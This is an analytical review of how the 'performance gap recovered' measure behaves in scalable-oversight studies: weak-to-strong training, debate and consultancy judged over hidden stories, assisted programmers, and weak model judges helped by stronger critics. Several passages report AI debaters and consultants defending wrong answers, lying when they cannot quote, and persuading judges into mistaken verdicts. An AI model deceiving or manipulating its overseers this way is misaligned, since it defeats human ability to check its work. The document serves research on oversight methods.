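With ANCHOR, the average shortfall was 5.45 points, of which 5.22 came from transfer and 0.23 from weak supervision. With plain training, it was 6.37 points, of which 1.15 came from weak supervision. The transfer part was still 5.22 because it does not involve the student. So about four-fifths of the shortfall after plain training would have remained if every label had been correct (calculated here). In a PGR with the test dataset's own model as the ceiling, that part would also count against the weak labels.

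Models trained on the other harmlessness datasets did better on PKU-SafeRLHF's test questions than the model trained on its own labels. The transfer part is therefore negative in all four of those comparisons, which lowers the overall average. In the other 20 it averages 7.4 points (calculated here), so the loss from moving to a new dataset was usually larger than the overall average.

### Counting from the untrained strong model

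PGR measures improvement from the supervisor's score, but the strong model may be able to beat the supervisor before it is trained on any weak labels. Burns and colleagues found this in some of their chess experiments. The large model had been pretrained on many chess games, and students with much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model without any training on puzzles.

In the earlier example, the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, so the PGR is 0.50. If the strong model scores 72% with no further training, training on the weak labels has made it worse. Using 72% instead of 60% as the baseline gives (70 − 72) / (80 − 72), or −0.25.

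Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, use the untrained strong model as their floor. They study a related problem, in which people can label easy questions correctly but not hard ones. They give a strong model easy questions with true labels, either as examples in the prompt or as training data, and test it on hard questions. Their measure is the *supervision gap recovered*:

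(score after easy data − score with no data) / (score after hard data − score with no data)

All three scores are for the same model on the same hard questions. Hase and colleagues chose this floor because an untrained strong model can greatly outperform a trained weak one, as it did in their experiments. Using the weak model's score instead would count ability the strong model already had as a gain from the training data.

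With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the fraction was usually between 0.70 and 1. Easy examples were almost as useful as hard ones for science questions, general-knowledge questions that require multi-step reasoning, and school mathematics. The fraction fell when the examples were much easier than the test. On university-level science questions, it was 0.74 with examples at US eighth-grade level and 0.57 with examples at third-grade level.

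The estimates vary greatly in precision. The fraction was 0.96 ± 0.10 for school science questions sorted by grade, and 0.72 ± 0.93 for the general-knowledge questions, a range from −0.21 to 1.65. Hase and colleagues describe both results as part of the same pattern, but the second estimate alone would support almost no conclusion about easy training data.

A low floor can also inflate this measure. On the mathematics questions as a whole, Llama 2 got 4.8% right without examples and 56.2% right with eight worked examples. Part of that rise probably comes from the model learning how to format its answers. If easy and hard examples teach formatting equally well, both scores rise together and the fraction moves towards 1, regardless of what the examples teach about mathematics. Hase and colleagues tested for such an effect with trivially simple examples in the right format and found that format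 alone did not explain their results, but they ran this test on the university science and general-knowledge questions, not on the mathematics.

The two fractions therefore measure different things. A supervision gap recovered of 0.80 means that training on correct labels for easy questions produced 80% of the improvement that training on correct labels for hard questions would have. Wrong labels lower PGR if the student copies them, but the main experiments of Hase and colleagues don't use wrong labels.

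Someone who already has a few true labels could skip the weak supervisor and train the strong model on them directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025), a mainly theoretical paper, reports PGR alongside an "outperforming ratio" that compares the student with a strong model trained this way. If the directly trained model does as well as the student, the weak supervisor has added nothing, however high the PGR. This comparison matters most to people who want to save on labelling, and less to Burns and colleagues, whose weak supervisor stands in for humans who could not supply true labels for a superhuman model's work.

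## Judges of debates over a text they cannot read

Khan and colleagues applied PGR to judges of debates about a hidden story. They measured the floor, the assisted score and the ceiling for their AI judges, but they did not have human judges read the stories, so they took the human ceiling from an earlier study. Debate closed 0.97 of the human gap if that ceiling is used, or 0.70 if the ceiling is a perfect score.

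### Hiding the story

The questions come from QuALITY, the story-comprehension test that Bowman and colleagues also used. Khan and colleagues kept only questions about science-fiction stories, most from the 1950s to the 1970s, which their judges were unlikely to have read. Every reader with unlimited time had answered these questions correctly, but fewer than half of those who saw the story for 45 seconds did. The judges chose between two of the four options, the right answer and the wrong one that careful readers had named as the most tempting.

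In debate, two copies of a language model read the whole story, typically about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and defend opposite answers for three rounds. The judge sees a transcript of at most 900 words, the same limit as in consultancy.

Debaters can support their claims with quotations. A program searches the story for the exact words, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and shows the judge whether each quotation is verified or unverified. The judges had instructions to trust only verified quotations, but the first AI judges believed both kinds equally until Khan and colleagues rewrote their instructions.

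The results depend heavily on this tool. The AI judge's accuracy fell when the debaters could argue but not quote, because a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. Accuracy was higher with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, but Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because debates that include them are closer to how people would use such a system. In a survey of the human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. The PGR in these experiments therefore measures debate combined with a reliable source of evidence, and Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to set-ups that have one.

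### AI judges and a moving gap

Khan and colleagues calculated PGR on 400 questions. GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters and the consultant. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model without access to the story picked the most persuasive one. Several AI judges of differing ability then read the same transcripts. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between a judge with no help and the same judge with the story.

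The paper highlights similar results for AI judges, which were 48% accurate with no help, 54% with consultancy, 75.6% with debate and 92.5% with the story. Debate closed 0.62 of the gap (27.6/44.5) and consultancy closed 0.13 (6/44.5; both fractions calculated here).

With consultancy, PGR fell as the judges became more capable, even though their accuracy with a consultant improved slightly, if anything. The drop is therefore not evidence that better judges were easier to mislead. PGR compares each judge's assisted score with its own floor (its score without the story) and ceiling (its score with the story), and these changed much more than the assisted score did. A more capable model does better with the story and may also guess better without it. If either the floor or the ceiling rises while the assisted score stays the same, PGR falls. The following invented scores show how large the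 effect can be.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | With the story | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 46% | 55% | 70% | 9/24 = 0.38 |
| Stronger | 50% | 56% | 92% | 6/42 = 0.14 |

The stronger judge is slightly more accurate with the consultant, yet its PGR is less than half as high.

The fall still reflects a weakness of consultancy. A stronger judge can answer much more accurately when it reads the story but hardly any more accurately with a consultant's help, so consultancy leaves more of the judge's ability unused. Debate was measured against the same floors and ceilings, but its accuracy rose with the judge's ability, and its lead over consultancy in PGR widened.

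Consultancy scores may have stayed flat because the AI judges accepted the consultant's answer too readily. According to the speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge accepted it about 90% of the time. If the judge does this whichever answer the consultant defends, it will be right about half of the time, and reading stories better will not help until it also rejects the consultant's answer more often. In follow-up work, the speaker's group trained a judge whose confidence better matched its accuracy. Even with this judge, debate was the only protocol in which more skilled debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

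Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo judge each transcript several times and took a majority vote. This raised accuracy by four points with debate and lowered it by up to half a point with consultancy. They count the drop as further evidence that consultancy gets worse as judges get stronger, but the evidence is weak because half a point is about two questions in 400.

### Human judges and a borrowed ceiling

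In the main human experiment, 21 paid judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions, each about a different story. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Letting the judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy.

The floor is 60%, the judges' accuracy when they saw only the question and its two answers. This figure comes from a later batch of 480 judgements on 24 different questions. Khan and colleagues used the same selection rules for each batch, but they acknowledge that the batches may still differ in difficulty.

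For the ceiling, they cite the 89% accuracy that readers of the stories achieved on the hard half of *QuALITY*. They expect experts to score at least this high on the questions in their study, because they kept only questions that every untimed reader answered correctly. They did not report a human PGR, so the fractions below are calculated here from their accuracies.

| Protocol | Ceiling of 89% | Ceiling of 100% |
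|---|---|---|
| Debate | 28/29 = 0.97 | 28/40 = 0.70 |
| Consultancy | 18/29 = 0.62 | 18/40 = 0.45 |

Debate closes more of the gap than consultancy with either ceiling, and would with any other. Both protocols have the same floor and the same gap, so the fraction for debate is always 28/18, or about 1.56, times the fraction for consultancy. The ranking depends only on the accuracies, and the evidence for it is good. The difference in accuracy was significant when judges read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and narrowly significant when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). Khan and colleagues also ran smaller trials before the main experiment, and debate beat consultancy in every one that included both.

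The ceiling also matters a great deal for the claim that debate makes people who have not read the story judge almost as well as those who have. The judges fell one point short of expert performance if the ceiling is 89%, and 12 points short if it is 100%.

The 89% is the accuracy of a majority vote. Three new readers answered each question in a sample of 367, and their majority answer was right on 89.1% of the hard ones. One reader alone would probably have scored lower. But those readers chose among four options, not two, and their sample still included questions on which earlier readers had disagreed. Both differences would make Khan's questions easier for a reader. The true ceiling is probably higher than 89%, as Khan and colleagues expect, but it may not be, because the 89% comes from a majority vote.

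The human judges' results also suggest a higher ceiling. When Khan and colleagues pooled the judgements of up to six people per question, none of whom had read the story, and weighted them by confidence, accuracy with debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Dividing by the gap to 89% would give a fraction between 1.21 and 1.31 (calculated here), although the comparison is unfair because the floor is for individuals. The pooled scores do show that groups can recover the answers from debates alone at least 95% of the time. A group that had read the whole story would presumably do at least as well.

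A ceiling close to the assisted score also makes the fraction sensitive to which questions and debaters the researchers used. Across all the batches, accuracy with finished debates ranged from 86% to 92%. With a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 89%, the fraction would range from 0.90 to 1.10, so the same kind of judge would have fallen short of the experts or overtaken them depending on the batch. If the ceiling were 100%, the fraction would range from 0.65 to 0.80 (both ranges calculated here).

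Measuring the ceiling would not have taken very long compared with the human study as a whole, which took over a thousand hours. The stories take up to about half an hour each to read, so three readers for each of the 47 stories would have needed roughly 70 hours (calculated here).

### Chance as the floor

Michael and colleagues had run a similar experiment the year before with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The 19 participants took turns debating and judging. The questions were the same kind, hard ones about hidden science-fiction stories, with two possible answers. A judge could ask questions and decide when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a significant difference (p = 0.04).

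Michael and colleagues estimate the ceiling on expert accuracy at about 92.5%, which by coincidence is also the score of Khan's AI judge with the story. They surveyed debaters, who had read the story, and asked them to rate how correct the official answer was on a scale from 1 to 5. The debaters gave a 3, meaning that the question could go either way, in 10% of cases, a 2 in 1% and a 1 in 2%. An expert who has an even chance on the 3s and gets all the 1s and 2s wrong would miss about 8% of the questions. Michael and colleagues add that the true ceiling may be higher because a debater can often guess the intended answer even while disagreeing with it.

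The two studies used very similar questions, so this estimate can also serve as a ceiling for Khan's human judges. Measured against it, the judges closed 0.86 of the gap with debate and 0.55 with consultancy (calculated here). These may be the fairest single figures for that study, although a ceiling estimated from a survey of debaters is less reliable than a measured score.

Michael and colleagues never had the judges answer questions without hearing any arguments, so they did not measure a floor. They compared the judges with chance, 50%. If chance is taken as the floor, the judges closed 34/42.5, or 0.80, of the gap to experts with debate and 24/42.5, or 0.56, with consultancy (calculated here).

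Judges who feel unsure may still do better than chance without help. Before the arguments began, the judges stated a probability for each answer, and in 91% of debates it was between 45% and 55%. But someone who puts 52% on one answer may be following a faint hunch, and faint hunches can be right more than half of the time. Khan's judges had to favor one answer because the form did not accept 50%, and without any help they picked the right answer 60% of the time.

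The wording of a question and its options can hint at the answer. In the original *QuALITY* experiments, the best model trained without the stories, on only the questions and options, got 43.3% right overall and 38.2% on the hard questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. People may notice similar clues. The judges in Michael's study also knew how the question writers worked and learned the right answer after each debate, so they could have got better at guessing.

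If their unassisted accuracy was also 60%, the fractions fall to 0.74 for debate and 0.43 for consultancy (calculated here). The assumed floor matters more for consultancy because its score is further from the ceiling, and a score near the ceiling gives a fraction close to 1 whatever the floor. With a floor of 50% instead of 60% and the ceiling at 89%, Khan's fraction for debate would still be 0.97, but the fraction for consultancy would rise from 0.62 to 0.72.

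People can also do worse than chance before they read a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), participants chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger flight or mirror life. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy was 41.3% before the debate and 57.6% after.

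With a perfect score as the ceiling, the fraction of the gap closed is 0.28 from the measured starting score of 41.3%, but only 0.15 from an assumed 50% (both calculated here). More than half of the people who don't know the answer choose a false statement that fits a common misconception, so assuming a starting score of 50% would have hidden nearly half of the improvement.

A measured floor also has error, however. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and in a group that size chance could easily move the average by five points (calculated here). The consultancy group started at 51.25%, ten points higher than the debate group, and ended at 48.75%. If the debate group started low partly because of unlucky guesses, some of its rise may be regression to the mean. Carro and colleagues did at least measure where each group began, which makes this problem visible.

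Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the debater and consultant, with human judges. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, and the difference was not significant. These accuracies close 0.66 and 0.71 of the gap from an assumed 50% to 92.5% (calculated here). GPT-4 was not good at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. The fraction of the gap closed therefore depends on the particular debaters or consultants as well as the method. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made their AI judge more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

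### Missing information and missing skill

Researchers still use the hidden-story design. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), for example, AI debaters argue over QuALITY stories that the judge cannot see. The design is appealing partly because an *information gap*, where the judge lacks a document, is much easier to measure than a *skill gap*, where the judge lacks the ability or background to understand the material.

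Researchers can close an information gap completely by giving the judge the document. The same judge can therefore supply both the floor, without the document, and the ceiling, with it, so the gap shows how much the document helped that judge. Researchers can't give a judge a missing skill this way, so the ceiling for a skill gap must come from another person or model, who will also differ from the judge in other ways and may be wrong where the judge is right.

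An information gap also tends to remain when the judge is more capable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes AI judges that looked for errors in answers, with and without the source document. A frontier model without the source did worse than a mid-tier model that had it. In answers that contained no errors, the judges marked 73–80% of the text as wrong without the source and 25–57% with it. By contrast, Carro and colleagues hid no document from their AI judges, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were right about 85% of the time before any debate, which left little room for improvement.

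Closing a high fraction of the gap on hidden stories does not show that debate would help a judge who lacks the skill to understand the material. A judge who has not read a story could still understand it, so when a debater quotes the decisive passage, the judge can see that it is decisive. The human debates in Michael's study revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, and that was usually enough. But a judge who cannot follow a proof may see all of it and still not know which debater has found the mistake.

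Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that there may be no passage to cite for some of what a model has learned. Michael and colleagues note that expert intuition built up from thousands of examples may have no short justification. Their judges also started with almost no opinion, so the experiment did not test whether debate can overcome a strong mistaken belief. Even with the stories, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the debates that Khan's human judges got wrong.

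Khan and colleagues had tried debates without hidden information before they turned to the stories. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, it did worse on nine out of ten tests than a single model that answered the questions directly. Claude 2, judging debates between copies of the more capable GPT-4, did no better on tests such as MMLU than it did alone, so the fraction of the gap closed would have been zero or negative. Khan and colleagues suspected that the weaker judge was not good enough at weighing arguments. Another problem was that the debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer to these questions.

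The PGR of about 60% therefore comes from the kind of task on which debate had turned out to work. Khan and colleagues say so in an appendix and recommend hidden stories to other researchers partly for this reason. But a reader who knows only the headline figure could take it for a typical result. Carro and colleagues review the work since then and conclude that, without hidden information, debate does not consistently beat having judges answer directly. Their own human judges did improve, though from a very low starting point.

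Dan Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, wrote in an online discussion that the early failures were not strong evidence against debate, since the team had tried for only a few weeks and had not trained any models. He thought hiding information from the judge was a good set-up for the time being. He wanted GPT-5, once it was released, to debate in front of a GPT-4 judge with nothing hidden, on tasks where GPT-5 alone did much better than GPT-4 alone. GPT-5's solo score would be the ceiling and GPT-4's the floor. If debate did not raise GPT-4's score even there, he would count that as evidence against debate.

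## Novice and expert programmers repairing AI-written code

A study has two possible expert ceilings if its experts work both with and without the help that the novices get. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such a study of programmers repairing faulty code in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*. The help closed 1.25, 0.56 or 0.48 of the gap, depending on the ceiling. Nobody hid information from the novices, so the gap was one of skill, unlike the gap in the debates about hidden stories.

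### Splitting a program into parts

The problems came from programming competitions, where a program must give the right output on every hidden test. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4 write a program for each problem, discarded the problems it had solved, and drew 30 at random from the rest, so all 30 programs were wrong to begin with.

Most of the 30 programmers were college students. The 19 non-experts could solve medium-level problems on the practice site LeetCode but hardly any of the hard ones. The 11 experts could solve hard problems, and six had won medals in national or international informatics olympiads. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their non-experts were still more skilled than real beginners, who might have benefited less from the help.

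Each programmer received a problem, a few example tests and a faulty program. They could submit repaired versions as they worked, and they finished when one passed all the hidden tests. A supervisor of a real system would rarely have such an automatic check, so the study measures how well people can fix a program but provides little evidence about whether they can tell that it is correct.

The help was a *decomposition*, the same program rewritten as several short functions, each with a description of its subtask. Wen and colleagues automatically compared the two versions' outputs on the tests and rejected any rewrite that behaved differently. The decomposition could make a bug easier to find but did not remove it.

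To learn which decompositions help, Wen and colleagues defined the *assistive value* of a decomposition as the area under a curve of the program's quality during the repair:

assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ (share of tests passed at time t) dt

Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests at first and all of them once someone has fixed it. Over 30 minutes, a fix after 10 minutes scores 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 24, and a fix after 20 minutes scores 0.4 × 20 + 1 × 10 = 18. A better final program and a faster repair both raise the score.

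Wen and colleagues had language models split programs in several ways, timed people repairing the versions, and asked them what had helped or hindered. They then picked five pairs of decompositions in which one had a much higher assistive value than the other and participants had explained why in their comments. They used these pairs as examples in prompts for GPT-4, which criticised a first decomposition of each new program, rewrote it in response, and chose among the resulting candidates.

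With these examples, GPT-4 could predict which of two decompositions had the higher assistive value 78.1% of the time. Programmers who judged without doing the repair were right 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. A mechanical rule that put every loop and if-statement in its own function produced the simplest pieces but did not help people much.

### One result with three ceilings

A repair counts as a success here only if the program passes every test. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

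| | Alone | With decomposition | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 9 of 30 (30.0%) | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 10 |
| Experts | 17 of 30 (56.7%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 10 |

The floor is the non-experts' score alone. Using the better of the human and model scores would give the same floor, because the problems were selected so that GPT-4 scored zero. GPT-4 was also poor at repairing its own work. On the full problem sets, a round of self-repair with the decompositions raised its share of correct programs only from 18.3% to 21.7% on one set and from 6.3% to 12.5% on the other.

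Wen and colleagues report the accuracies without turning them into a fraction. The fractions here are calculated from the counts.

| Ceiling | Fraction of the gap closed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 10/8 = 1.25 | Can non-experts with help do the work that experts now do without it? |
| Experts with help | 10/18 = 0.56 | If everyone has the help, how close do non-experts come to experts? |
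| Perfect score | 10/21 = 0.48 | What share of the non-experts' failures did the help remove? |

Assistance did not narrow the gap between non-experts and experts. Experts led by eight problems, or 26.7 percentage points, when neither group had help, and by the same margin when both did. Wen and colleagues emphasise that assisted non-experts matched unassisted experts, which is also true.

Which statement matters depends on who can get the help. An organisation with no experts to spare would care that its ordinary programmers, with help, can match unassisted experts. An organisation that can also give the decompositions to experts still has a good reason to use experts, since they would repair 27 programs to the non-experts' 19. For scalable oversight, the comparison with unassisted experts is useful mainly because it shows that help can make up for missing skill, though it does not show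 that skill no longer matters.

The two groups benefited equally only if the benefit is counted in problems solved. Non-experts' successes more than doubled while experts' rose by 59%, so by that measure the help seems to narrow the gap. But it removed 10 of the experts' 13 failures and only 10 of the non-experts' 21, which makes it seem more useful to experts (all figures calculated here). The assisted experts also had only three problems left to gain. On an easier set, they might have solved every problem, and the gap would then have narrowed because the test left them no room to improve.

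The counts are too small to support a fraction with two decimal places. If the unassisted experts had repaired one more program, the fraction with their score as the ceiling would have been 10/9, or 1.11. With one fewer, it would have been 10/7, or 1.43. The non-experts led the experts by only two programs, which could easily be luck, so "matched", the word that Wen and colleagues use, describes the result better than 1.25, which suggests a lead of a quarter of the gap. The fractions for the other two ceilings are steadier because those ceilings are further from the floor. One expert success more or fewer changes the 0.56 to 0.53 or 0.59, and a perfect score does not vary.

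The scores also depend on who worked on which problem. Wen and colleagues assigned problems at random and never gave anyone the same problem twice, so a group's assisted and unassisted results on any given problem came from different people. Six of the 11 experts were medallists, so the ceiling could move by a problem or two depending on which problems the medallists got.

### When the experts have no help

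The fraction also exceeds 1 on two of the tests in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (calculated here). On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 0.051 alone and 0.277 with language models, while experts scored 0.222, so the fraction is 1.32. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 0.104 alone and 0.413 with the models, while experts scored 0.310, so the fraction is 1.50. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and worked without language models. Nobody tested them with the models, so it is unclear from these scores whether the models narrow the gap or improve everyone's scores.

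Help does not always improve skilled people's performance as much as it did in the programming study. In the study by Jain and colleagues, practice raised the fact-checkers' unassisted accuracy over the whole set of sentences to 82.7%, after which they no longer gained significantly from the AI's evidence. If those practised raters set the ceiling, it would make little difference whether they had that evidence, but one can know this only by measuring them with and without it.

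Some evidence suggests that help can narrow the gap in programming too. *RTMS* (2026) describes an experiment in which people debugged code with different kinds of feedback or with none. More expert programmers did better overall, but the correlation between expertise and performance was significant only in the group without feedback. This suggests that feedback may narrow the gap, but the correlations could be about the same size even if only one was significant. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that AI acts as an equaliser on narrow, well-defined programming tasks, and that the pattern seems to shift on more complex problems. Competition problems are well defined but hard, so it is not obvious which pattern to expect from Wen's programmers.

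Human experts also no longer set the upper limit of performance on this kind of task. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports an AI system that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the contestants' time limits, while the best human scored 498.27. Repeating the study with that system would require much harder problems to find 30 that it fails, and unassisted experts might score close to zero on those.

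### Time and understanding

The decompositions also saved time. Non-experts took 40 minutes without them to get the programs to pass 68% of their tests on average, and 12 minutes with them, which is 3.3 times as fast. Experts became 2.4 times as fast, and both improvements were statistically significant.

The fraction does not count time saved. If the help had let non-experts repair the same nine programs in a third of the time, the fraction would still have been 0, whatever the ceiling. The time saving also concerns partial accuracy, and a program that passes 68% of its tests is still wrong, so the result does not show that fully correct repairs came 3.3 times as fast.

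Time and accuracy are hard to separate because working faster raises scores when there is a deadline. Wen and colleagues told programmers they could stop after 30 minutes on a problem, but they report that unassisted non-experts spent at least 74 minutes and unassisted experts at least 68, so many people evidently continued. A strict 30-minute limit would probably have lowered the unassisted scores more than the assisted ones, and the unassisted scores set both the floor and the ceiling for the 1.25. Researchers could instead put average assistive values into the formula, which would give credit for speed, but the result would depend on T, the length of time over which they measured.

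Wen and colleagues found that the decompositions helped most on problems that had taken non-experts more than 40 minutes, and hardly at all on those that had taken less than 25. This is plausible, since short repairs leave little time to save. But if they sorted the problems by how long each took without help, some of the difference is regression to the mean. A problem may have taken long because it happened to go to a slow programmer, and the next person would then be faster even without help.

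A score can also fail to measure whether people understand what they have produced. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals the same AI agent and 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute label. Six of the 12 novices produced a working analysis with example results, compared with two of the eight experts. But experts averaged 51% on questions about their own work, while novices averaged 22%. Many of the models were circular because they predicted a label made from the same data they took as input. Two experts noticed this in their own models, but no novices did.

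Everyone in Ma's study had the agent, so there is no baseline of unassisted novices from which to calculate the fraction of the gap closed. Assisted novices did better than assisted experts on completeness but worse on understanding, though the sample was small and participants rated their own expertise. Unlike the non-experts in Wen's programming study, who had hidden tests that showed when a program was wrong, Ma's novices had no such check and could finish the task without knowing that the result was worthless.

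### Steering a software specification

Zhou and colleagues write that their question-based system for specifying websites lets non-experts produce "expert-level" documents, but no expert wrote a specification for comparison or steered the model. In their design, the expert only evaluates the result, and a language model did most of the evaluation.

Zhou and colleagues measured the distance to a target document, which a language model had written from the features of a real website. The ceiling is therefore a perfect match with the target. A software professional who answered the same questions might also fall well short of it, because an excellent specification can still omit features that the original website had. To measure an expert ceiling, the study would have needed professionals to steer the same models towards the same targets, ideally both in ordinary conversation and with the new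 system.

They did include another possible floor, the score of a coding tool that wrote the specification from the user's first request without any conversation. The fractions below are this report's own calculations, with a perfect score as the ceiling.

| Model | No conversation | Free-form conversation | New system | Fraction from no conversation | Fraction from free-form conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
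| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

With Claude and Gemini, free-form conversation did worse than no conversation, so using it as the baseline makes improvements look larger. The headline improvement of 54% comes from Gemini, where that baseline is lowest.

The Gemini scores are also hard to reconcile with the scores for the five sections of each specification. The simple average of the section scores is 0.403 for free-form conversation and 0.528 for the new system, which would make the improvement 31% and the fraction 0.21 (calculated here). Sections with more requirements may carry more weight in the overall scores, but no single set of weights gives both 0.359 and 0.554.

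The language model that simulated the non-expert had access to the target document when it answered questions. Zhou and colleagues also hired one human non-expert, who worked through ten cases with GPT-5. The specifications came closer to their targets as this person answered more questions.

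## Weak model judges helped by stronger model critics

When a stronger model criticises an answer for a weaker judge, researchers can score the critic's own verdict as well as the judge's. The critic's accuracy can serve as the ceiling, because a judge that copied the critic would reach it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives the scores needed to calculate how much of the gap to this ceiling the judge closes, for five pairs of models. In three pairs, debate brought the judge roughly level with the critic. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the unassisted judge, or worse, so there was no measurable gap to close.

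### Three scores for five pairs

In each pair, the stronger model wrote a solution to a problem. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution. After the two roles had argued for two rounds, the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Unlike the judges in the hidden-story debates, it could see everything the debaters saw. The code tasks were 976 programming-competition problems with hidden tests. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from example grids and produce the next grid exactly.

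The main baseline was open consultancy, in which the stronger model defended its own solution. The judges also marked solutions without hearing any arguments, and this "answer only" score is the natural floor. The judge's own success rate at solving the problems would be a poor floor because checking solutions is a different task. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the logic puzzles but marked 75.8% of the proposed answers correctly.

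| Stronger model / judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Critic | Fraction of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 75.8% | 80.8% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 63.0% | 69.7% | 80.7% | 78.2% | 1.17 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 78.3% | 80.5% | 87.9% | 89.4% | 0.86 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 83.3% | 81.9% | 83.1% | 79.8% | none |
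| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.6% | 76.4% | none |

The accuracies are derived from the published error rates. The fractions were calculated for this report, on a scale where 0 is the answer-only accuracy and 1 is the critic's accuracy. The sets of questions differ slightly between some columns.

Elasky and colleagues mainly report *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions even when one kind is more common. For each kind, the F1 score is:

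F1 = 2 × right verdicts on that kind / (2 × right verdicts on that kind + all wrong verdicts)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that endorses every solution has an accuracy of 60.8%, but its F1 is 0.756 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.378.

Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points of macro-F1 in the Gemini pair, 15.7 in the Opus pair and 14.0 in the larger Qwen pair, all statistically significant. The differences in the other two pairs, 1.4 and −0.2 points, were not significant, though the experiment could have missed a benefit of three to five points. Where debate helped, it was mostly because judges endorsed fewer wrong solutions. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly endorsed a solution on 18.3% of the puzzles with consultancy and 8.3% with debate.

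A commenter on the researchers' online post objected that macro-F1 can favour debate simply because consultancy makes judges agree more often. Elasky and colleagues replied with other measures, including plain accuracy, which also rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three successful pairs and by about one point or less in the others. The same commenter thought a critic who is free to agree makes the protocol more like an elaborate grader than a debate, and the researchers accepted that it is not adversarial.

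### When the critic is no better than the judge

The last two rows of the table have no usable fraction. In the smaller Qwen pair, the critic was 1.5 points more accurate than the judge was when given only the answer. Debate raised the judge's accuracy by 2.7 points, so the formula gives 1.80. This is the highest of the five values, even though debate had no detectable benefit over consultancy in this pair. If consultancy is used as the floor instead, the gap is 0.0 points and the fraction is undefined (calculated here).

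In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was less accurate than the unassisted judge. As on the biology benchmark MBCT, both the gain and the gap are negative, so the formula gives a misleading positive result of 0.06. Elasky and colleagues describe critic and judge as within noise of each other in both pairs. But the gpt-oss critic made about 35 more mistakes than the unassisted judge on 982 problems (calculated here), which suggests that it may really have been worse.

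With a perfect score as the ceiling, the fractions of the gap closed are 0.66, 0.48, 0.44, −0.01 and 0.11, in the order of the table (calculated here). The critic's score helps to determine whether the judge failed to use good advice or had none to use, which these fractions do not show.

The choice of floor matters even more in mathematics. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a post about the same project, added competition mathematics for three of the pairs. These are the judges' macro-F1 scores.

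| Stronger model / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

The post counts the larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair as successes because debate beat consultancy. But all three judges did worse with consultancy than with the answer alone, apparently because the consultant persuaded them to agree when they should not have. Compared with the answer alone, debate raised the judge's score by 4.9 points in the larger Qwen pair, made almost no difference for gpt-oss, and lowered the smallest judge's score by 5.0 points. The post gives no critic scores for mathematics, so one cannot calculate how much of the judge-critic gap debate closed there.

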